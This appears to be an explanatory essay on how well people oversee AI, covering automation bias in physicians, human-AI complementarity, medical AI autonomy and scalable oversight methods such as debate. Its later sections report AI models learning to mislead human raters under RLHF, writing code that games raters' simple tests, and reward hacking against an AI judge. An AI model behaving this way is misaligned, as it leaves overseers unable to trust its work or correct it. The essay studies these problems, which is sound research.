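*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human and that the task does not require attention to what makes a person unique. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud, but not for therapy or job interviews.

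The two conditions predict the average result well, but they predict results in individual settings less well. In the supplementary tables of *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the true effects where both conditions held had a standard deviation of about 0.31 around an average of 0.27, with a few outliers removed. If these effects follow a bell curve, people would still prefer humans to AI in about one in five such settings.

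According to MIT Sloan, the ratings also came from coders outside the experiments, who judged how capable people would think AI was in each context and how much the task called for personalization. A rating for a whole context can't explain why people in the same context behave differently. For example, ranking states by air traffic is equally impersonal before and after someone sees the model make a mistake, yet seeing the mistake changed people's choices. People also thought the model was less capable afterward, which fits the theory, but Dietvorst and colleagues found that this loss of confidence only partly explained why seeing the model perform made it less popular. The matchmaking experiment is also difficult for the theory to explain, since predicting attraction seems about as personal as a task can be.

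Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 440 results on consumers and found that they preferred humans by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference also varied widely with the context. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, according to the project's website, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*.

Perceived capability is probably the more important of the two conditions for overseers. A patient may want a doctor who treats her as an individual, but an overseer is usually judging someone else's case. More importantly, these meta-analyses measure whether people prefer AI, not whether they are right to. An overseer who likes an algorithm and accepts everything it produces counts as appreciating it, even when it is wrong.

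### Accepting wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan to test whether training protects doctors against an AI's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

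Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so if performance on the other cases did not change, the adjusted drop in reasoning score on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

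Automation bias may not explain all of this loss, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case and no group worked without AI. Suppose a physician would score 70% on difficult cases working alone, 90% with good advice and 62% with bad advice. The trial would record a loss of 28 percentage points, but only 8 would come from following bad advice. The other 20 would come from not having good advice. The trial shows that physicians often failed to make up for bad advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have with no advice.

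Experience only partly protects people from accepting bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

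Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence of reliability, but the radiologists had no reason to become suspicious later, because nobody told them when a suggestion was wrong. This may be the main difference from Dietvorst's experiments, where people saw the true result after each forecast. People tend to abandon an algorithm when they find out about its errors, even if it is better than they are, and to keep following it when they don't. In medicine, where the true diagnosis may take months to emerge, following bad advice seems the more likely problem.

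Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two additions to the recommendations:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations; and
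- a score and a green, amber or red light for each case, which came from averaging the ratings of three other language models.

Physicians who saw both additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested them together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because it marked which recommendations to doubt. It is also more than a nudge, because it gives physicians a second opinion from three other systems.

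The light may work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones, but language models may share some of the mistakes they make naturally. Real errors should also be much rarer than one in two, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, and physicians may learn to ignore them.

### Explanations

Having the AI explain its answers, a common proposal, helps people reject wrong ones only if those come with visibly worse explanations. A language model can argue fluently for both right and wrong answers, and *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the model's assured tone conveys more confidence than the answer warrants.

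*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) tested this with lay people and primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin diseases with help from an AI. Explanations written by a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is consistent with the explanations making every answer more persuasive. The AI's errors misled experienced physicians much less. They could compare the explanation with what they saw on the skin, while lay people had to judge it mostly by how convincing it sounded.

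Explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a study at Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees decide how much stock to send to each store. The employees received recommendations from two models, only one of which they could interpret. They followed the model they couldn't interpret more closely, and made better decisions with it when demand was uncertain. Interviews suggested that when employees could see the reasoning, they found things to correct in it because they overestimated how well they understood the problem. The paper calls this overconfident troubleshooting.

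The lay people in the dermatology study could not find real faults, and the employees at Tapestry saw faults that did not exist. In both cases, an explanation changed how much people relied on the AI but did not help them judge when to rely on it. An explanation is more useful if it contains a claim the overseer can check, such as "this lesion has an irregular border" or "this store sold out last week".

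### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" both fail

Managers who see too many bad overrides tend to tell staff to trust the system, and after a serious error they tell staff to be more sceptical. Both instructions change how much evidence staff demand before overriding, but not how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The table applies this to the reviewer from the break-even example. The first three rows show that reviewer at different levels of suspicion but with the same ability. The last row shows someone better at telling right advice from wrong, with a sensitivity of 2.5 instead of 1.88. All figures assume the standard bell-curve model.

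| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Accuracy if AI is wrong 5% of the time | 20% of the time | 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting | 30% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% |
| Original | 50% | 3% | 94.7% | 87.6% | 78.2% |
| More suspicious | 70% | 8.7% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 70% | 2.4% | 96.2% | 92.1% | 86.6% |

Each of the first three attitudes beats the other two at one error rate, so no single level of trust suits every system. A single level may not suit every task for one system either, if that system is wrong 5% of the time on routine cases and 40% on unusual ones. The more discerning reviewer does better at all three error rates.

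Deferring to ChatGPT was a bad policy for the physicians in a trial where half of its recommendations were wrong, but it could be a good one with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, unless the missed errors are especially harmful. The physicians couldn't know which situation they were in. A benchmark score would have helped them estimate how often the tool was wrong, but not which of the six recommendations to reject. To identify those, they needed evidence about the individual case, from their own knowledge, a test result or a second system that doesn't make the same mistakes.

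## When a person and an AI together beat the AI alone

An overseer with some evidence of their own can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. When a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, researchers call it complementarity. It depends on how much weight each one's judgment gets and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose an AI and a shop's buyer both forecast how many thousand coats the shop will sell. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the buyer's have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are unrelated, the best mix is 80% of the AI's forecast plus 20% of the buyer's. Its error variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the AI alone, so the buyer improves the forecast despite being much less accurate. But a plain average of the two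 forecasts has an error variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the buyer.

In general, the best weight for the AI is

*w* = (*h*² − ρ*ah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2ρ*ah*),

where *a* and *h* are the standard deviations of the AI's and the human's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The human gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The table shows how quickly the buyer's contribution shrinks as the errors become more alike.

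| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the buyer | Variance of the best mix | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Once the correlation reaches *a*/*h*, which is 0.5 here, the buyer deserves no weight. To see why, imagine that all clues about coat sales are equally informative, and that the AI has four of them and the buyer has one. If the buyer's clue is new, the best forecast averages all five clues, so the AI gets four-fifths of the weight. If the buyer's clue is one of the AI's four, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the buyer has nothing to add. (Above 0.5, the formula gives the buyer a negative weight, but few organizations would have enough data to justify moving a forecast away from what their buyer thinks.)

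Even when a buyer has something to add, giving their estimate too much weight can make the mix worse than the AI alone. The mix beats the AI alone only if the buyer's weight is less than twice the best weight, which means below 40% when the errors are unrelated and below 25% when their correlation is 0.25. These limits fall as the AI improves. If the standard deviation of the AI's errors falls to 0.5 and the buyer stays the same, the buyer's best weight is about 6% even with unrelated errors, and a correlation of 0.25 is enough to reduce it to zero.

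People and language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found positive correlations between human and model errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them.

Byun and Wilder also show why this matters to someone who knows only that the AI has at least some minimum skill. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or negatively correlated with them, the person can give the AI a small weight and be certain to do better than they would alone. If the errors are positively correlated, the improvement is certain only when the AI's minimum skill and the noise in the person's own estimate are large enough to outweigh the shared error. In that case, the person is relying on the AI mostly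 because their own judgement is poor.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by six. A doctor who sees the shadow should put the probability at 60%. An AI given the same X-ray also reports 60%. If the doctor treats the report as a second, independent sign, they multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 90%, although the report adds no new evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

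A second opinion based on different evidence can be very useful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both examine the patient and flag the disease, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

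Amin and colleagues built a model of what happens between these extremes. The person and the AI each draw clues from a common pool, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each of them is but treats their evidence as independent. After seeing the AI's estimate, the person has an average squared error of

1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*².

Here *A* is the precision of the AI's evidence, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. *T* is the total precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what everyone knew beforehand. The first term is the error the person would make if there were no overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

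Amin and colleagues call it augmentation when seeing the AI's estimate makes the person more accurate, impairment when it makes the person less accurate, and automation when the AI does best alone. The table gives the model's results when the person's evidence and the prior knowledge both have a precision of 1.

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | Person does best alone | Person with AI does best | AI does best alone |
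|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never | AI precision below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 60% | AI precision below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 80% | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's is below half, even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, because it mostly repeats what they already know and they take the repetition as confirmation. Suppose the overlap is 80% and the person and the AI are equally good, each with an average squared error of 0.50 alone, on a scale where guessing without evidence scores 1. Using both reduces the error to 0.47 if the person allows for the overlap, but raises it to 0.51 if they neglect it.

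Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do better than a person and an AI together if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their model allows an exception. Suppose half of the person's evidence is unavailable to the AI, such as what a doctor feels when pressing on a patient's abdomen, and the overlap is 40%. Even an AI that has used all the evidence available to it has a precision of only 1.25, below the 1.71 it would need to do better alone. New sensors could change that by giving the AI access to more of the doctor's evidence.

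Based on the model, Amin and colleagues also recommend that developers train AI to predict what people miss. An AI that gets better at reading what its user has already read will score higher on benchmarks but may add little to the user's judgement.

### The evidence from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table compares, in standard deviations, the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

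| Experiments | Effect of combining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People with AI did much better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. So an organization that compares its staff's performance before and after they get an AI tool will probably see an improvement, but may never find out that the tool alone would have done better.

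One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

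A simpler possible explanation is that people stick too closely to their own opinion whether or not they are the better judge. Suppose someone always moves 30% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, as many participants roughly did in the experiments on advice. With the numbers from the coat example and unrelated errors, the variance of the combined estimate is 2.05 when the AI is the better forecaster, compared with 4 for the person alone and 1 for the AI alone. When the person is the better forecaster, it is 0.85, compared with 1 for the person alone and 4 for the AI alone. The same habit produces a gain when the person is better and a loss when the AI is better, as in the meta-analysis, even if the person has no skill at knowing when to trust the AI.

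The effect also depended on the type of task. Combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, and raised it by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Most overseers choose between fixed options, because they decide whether to accept or reject an output.

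In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis therefore mainly covers one way of combining people and AI, which is not the most promising one. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a good record. This fits the older finding that formulas combine evidence better than people do.

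### Would people learn to do better?

Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that a typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

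Combining people with AI had an average effect of +0.12 when people got feedback on which answers were wrong and −0.17 when they didn't, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The effect was then +0.30 with feedback, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and −0.31 without it, which was clearly negative. People can learn from explanations which kinds of reasoning to distrust, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

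This evidence is weak, because no study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and only 24 results come from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Feedback can also backfire, as it did with Dietvorst's participants, but they had to choose one method for a whole series of forecasts. Feedback is probably more useful when people can decide case by case and something about each case shows whether the AI is likely to be right. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with published data on each trial and found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

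### Radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested complementarity with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the AI's probability for each condition, and in some they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI used only the X-ray. Because many of the conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

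The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own reading reached 88%, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's probability lacked. Some of that information came from the clinical history, since seeing it reduced radiologists' errors by 4%.

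Seeing the AI's probabilities, however, did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero but fell when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it wasn't, and they gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. The first mistake can explain why the AI's help sometimes made them worse, because it sometimes moves people in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain that, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still gains.

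Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and from one patient's X-ray a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of it while the AI estimates 30%. Since 30% is above the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same X-ray, which may be a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI reported between 20% and 60%, while the researchers' model of an ideal reader lowered them.

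*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (July 2026), an experiment in which the AI gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight. Individuals vary in how much they benefit from AI help. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

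Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend routing, which means following a rule that decides whose answer to use in each case. Taking account of the cost of radiologists' time, they calculate that the best rule sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer, and rarely to a radiologist who does. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, the rule would send many more cases to radiologists who see the AI's answer.

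The AI in this experiment was an academic system from 2019, so the exact figures are out of date. A stronger AI would probably take over more of the cases, unless it also used the clinical history and so duplicated more of what radiologists know.

Hospital records show how often radiologists disagree with an AI more clearly than they show who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings and 84% of its positive ones. This gap may exist because more of the positive findings were wrong, rather than because radiologists were reluctant to accept bad news from a machine. For example, if 10% of patients had a clot, and the AI caught 90% of clots and wrongly flagged 2% of patients without one, a radiologist who was always right would agree with 99% of its negative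 findings and only 83% of its positive ones.

### Diagnosing written cases

In a 2024 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who used GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a median score of 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suspected that the doctors didn't know how to use the model well.

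Members of the same group then tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers, and others saw it afterwards.

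Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources such as medical websites. The AI alone averaged 87%. Its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the trial had only 30 AI answers to compare, too few to show that they were equally good. The new workflow brought doctors roughly up to the AI's level but did not achieve complementarity, because neither group beat the AI alone.

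Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement since 2024, because the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. The doctors' experience with generative AI may also have helped, since about a third of those in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in the later one.

When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The analysis helped more often than it hurt, but a hospital would want to measure the risk of worse answers before using such a system.

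The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. An AI that copies the doctor's ideas also copies the doctor's errors, which makes its agreement less informative. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and could still show the AI's analysis to the doctor afterwards.

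Written cases give a doctor and an AI little chance to complement each other, because both read the same text. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath after walking from the waiting room, or get a different story by asking a question again. But someone also has to decide what to ask and examine, and the trial didn't test how well doctors or the AI would do that.

### The argument for taking doctors out of the loop

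In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that supervision by doctors may soon make care worse. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills. Since combining people with a better AI tends to reduce performance, they conclude that doctors who correct the AI's work are likely to add more errors than they remove. They predict that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

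*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites some large performance gaps. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 16% of a subset of 302. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. For its claim about supervision, the essay cites the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

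The evidence that AI can beat doctors at these tasks is stronger than the evidence that supervision makes care worse. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measured average results when people could overrule a better AI, usually without training or feedback, so it doesn't show that every form of supervision is harmful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a better workflow removed most of the gap. The essay also treats old studies inconsistently. According to epocrates, it dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled all date from before July 2023. Their age matters less if the result depends only on whether the person or the AI is better, but nobody has shown that it does.

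Most of the evidence also comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that doing better on measurable steps does not always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that higher scores for diagnosis and planning are not enough to establish better care, though it tested AI as an aid to clinicians and so doesn't show how an AI would do alone.

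Three of the four authors have business interests in health care or AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The lead author, health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a reason to check which studies the essay includes and which it sets aside, though they don't make its argument wrong.

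The main professional bodies disagree, though their members have a stake in the outcome. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The same week, the American Medical Association published a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that practicing medicine involves more than a diagnostic test and that doctors "have to be in the loop". Patients may want a doctor for reasons other than accuracy, but that doesn't rebut the essay's claim that a doctor's corrections would make the AI's diagnoses worse.

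The essay makes an exception for radiology, where it says people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. But in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI help did not improve the average radiologist's reading of chest X-rays, which casts doubt on even that exception. A direct test of the essay's claim would randomly assign real patients to an AI, a doctor or a doctor with AI, and compare the patients' health afterwards. Current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI working alone in clinics.

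## Helping people judge AI answers they cannot check unaided

When overseers rate answers to train an AI, their mistakes can affect far more than the answers they rated. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters' careless slips largely cancel out because they favour no particular kind of answer, but consistent errors do not. Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If the model starts to back its wrong answers with invented quotations, and raters then approve 65% of those answers, overall approval rises to 72.5%. Training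 will reinforce this change even though the model is no more accurate.

### Training on raters' mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. They trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

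Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three versions of the experiment, while accuracy barely changed. In one version, raters approved 41% of the wrong answers about stories before training and 65% afterwards. They misjudged whether an answer was right 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The programming task shows how a model can learn to exploit raters' habits. In a pilot, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Raters' error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

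The results about stories are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, found that the training code cut off each story after 482 tokens (short pieces of text), although the stories averaged about 5,000. The model therefore usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. With the full stories, accuracy rose along with the reward. But they had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy was lower but no longer fell during training, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. They did not repeat the test with human raters.

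Wen and colleagues replied that real raters don't have time to read long sources either. That is a fair description of many raters, but it does little to justify withholding the story from the model. The programming result looks more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept the general danger, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback.

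A newer experiment found the same problem when an AI did the rating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer was right. The judge's scores kept rising during training, but after a while the share of correct answers fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues could see it only because they had an answer key. A developer without one would have seen the scores improve and continued training.

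### The trouble with simple deference

Raters who use an aid should judge answers more accurately than they would by believing whatever the AI says. This standard is hard to meet when the AI is usually right, and some early aids that met it may have done so in a way that won't last.

In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model while answering difficult questions did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), obtained the transcripts and found that, on questions testing factual knowledge, people sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer than when they ended up with the right one. The averages were 5.6 and 4.5 messages, according to the 2026 version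 of the paper, and people did best when they sent none.

Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets the 30% right and the model gets 70% of the remainder right, for a total of 79%. That is nine points higher than the model alone, even though nobody checked the answers the person didn't already know. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the total is 96.5% and the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points.

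The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task about long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to rely on. Still, success on questions that people can partly answer themselves is weak evidence that they can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

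### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, choosing between two possible answers each time. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Half of the participants first read an argument the model had written for each answer, which was meant to make them consider that the model might be wrong.

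Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If they had always accepted the model's answer, they would have been right 75% of the time. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, and people who read them moved less towards the model's answer.

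The two groups together corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, a good rate for people who knew almost nothing about the subjects. But their overall accuracy implies that they also answered incorrectly about 100 of the 576 questions the model got right, so they did worse than the model, as the break-even rule would predict.

Some of the corrections were also luck, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed a contradiction in its replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it won't work when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

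### Guided research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people access to the web and much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

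The group with the lists was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, both below the 75% that simple deference would again have scored. Experts who looked at the lists for the wrong answers judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. A small comparison group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them did better than everyone in the main study and two did worse than nearly everyone, so the average is weak evidence of how such a group would usually do.

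Research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Becoming more confident in a particular wrong answer can be reasonable. Suppose you think an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that a wrong answer would contain one false claim among six. If you check two claims and both are true, your confidence should rise to 82%. But if the answer is wrong, you have a one-in-three chance of finding the false claim, which should reduce your confidence to zero. Your average confidence across many wrong answers should therefore fall to about 55%.

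In the experiment it rose instead, and participants' notes suggest why. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right, even when they had barely understood the subject. The study included only 12 wrong answers, which may have been unusually hard to refute. Still, a reviewer who reports researching an AI's answer for 20 minutes may have done little more than collect reasons to believe it.

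### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI judges which answer is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognize it when an opponent points it out.

Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $3 million, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add up the invoices. The opponent asks for the totals of the first 512 invoices and the last 512. If the grand total is wrong, either these two figures don't add up to it, which the judge can see at once, or at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for it to be split again. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can look up.

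The truth has an advantage here because the opponent can find the error, the dispute shrinks to something the judge can check, and the judge checks it. Many real disputes don't meet these conditions. An argument may be so long and tangled that the honest side knows something is wrong but can't say where, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Or the dispute may come down to a question on which the judge has a firm but mistaken intuition, so the dishonest side only has to appeal to that intuition.

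Experimental results broadly match these conditions. Debate has done best where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the benefit in those experiments therefore came from the debaters finding evidence, rather than from the judge evaluating it better.

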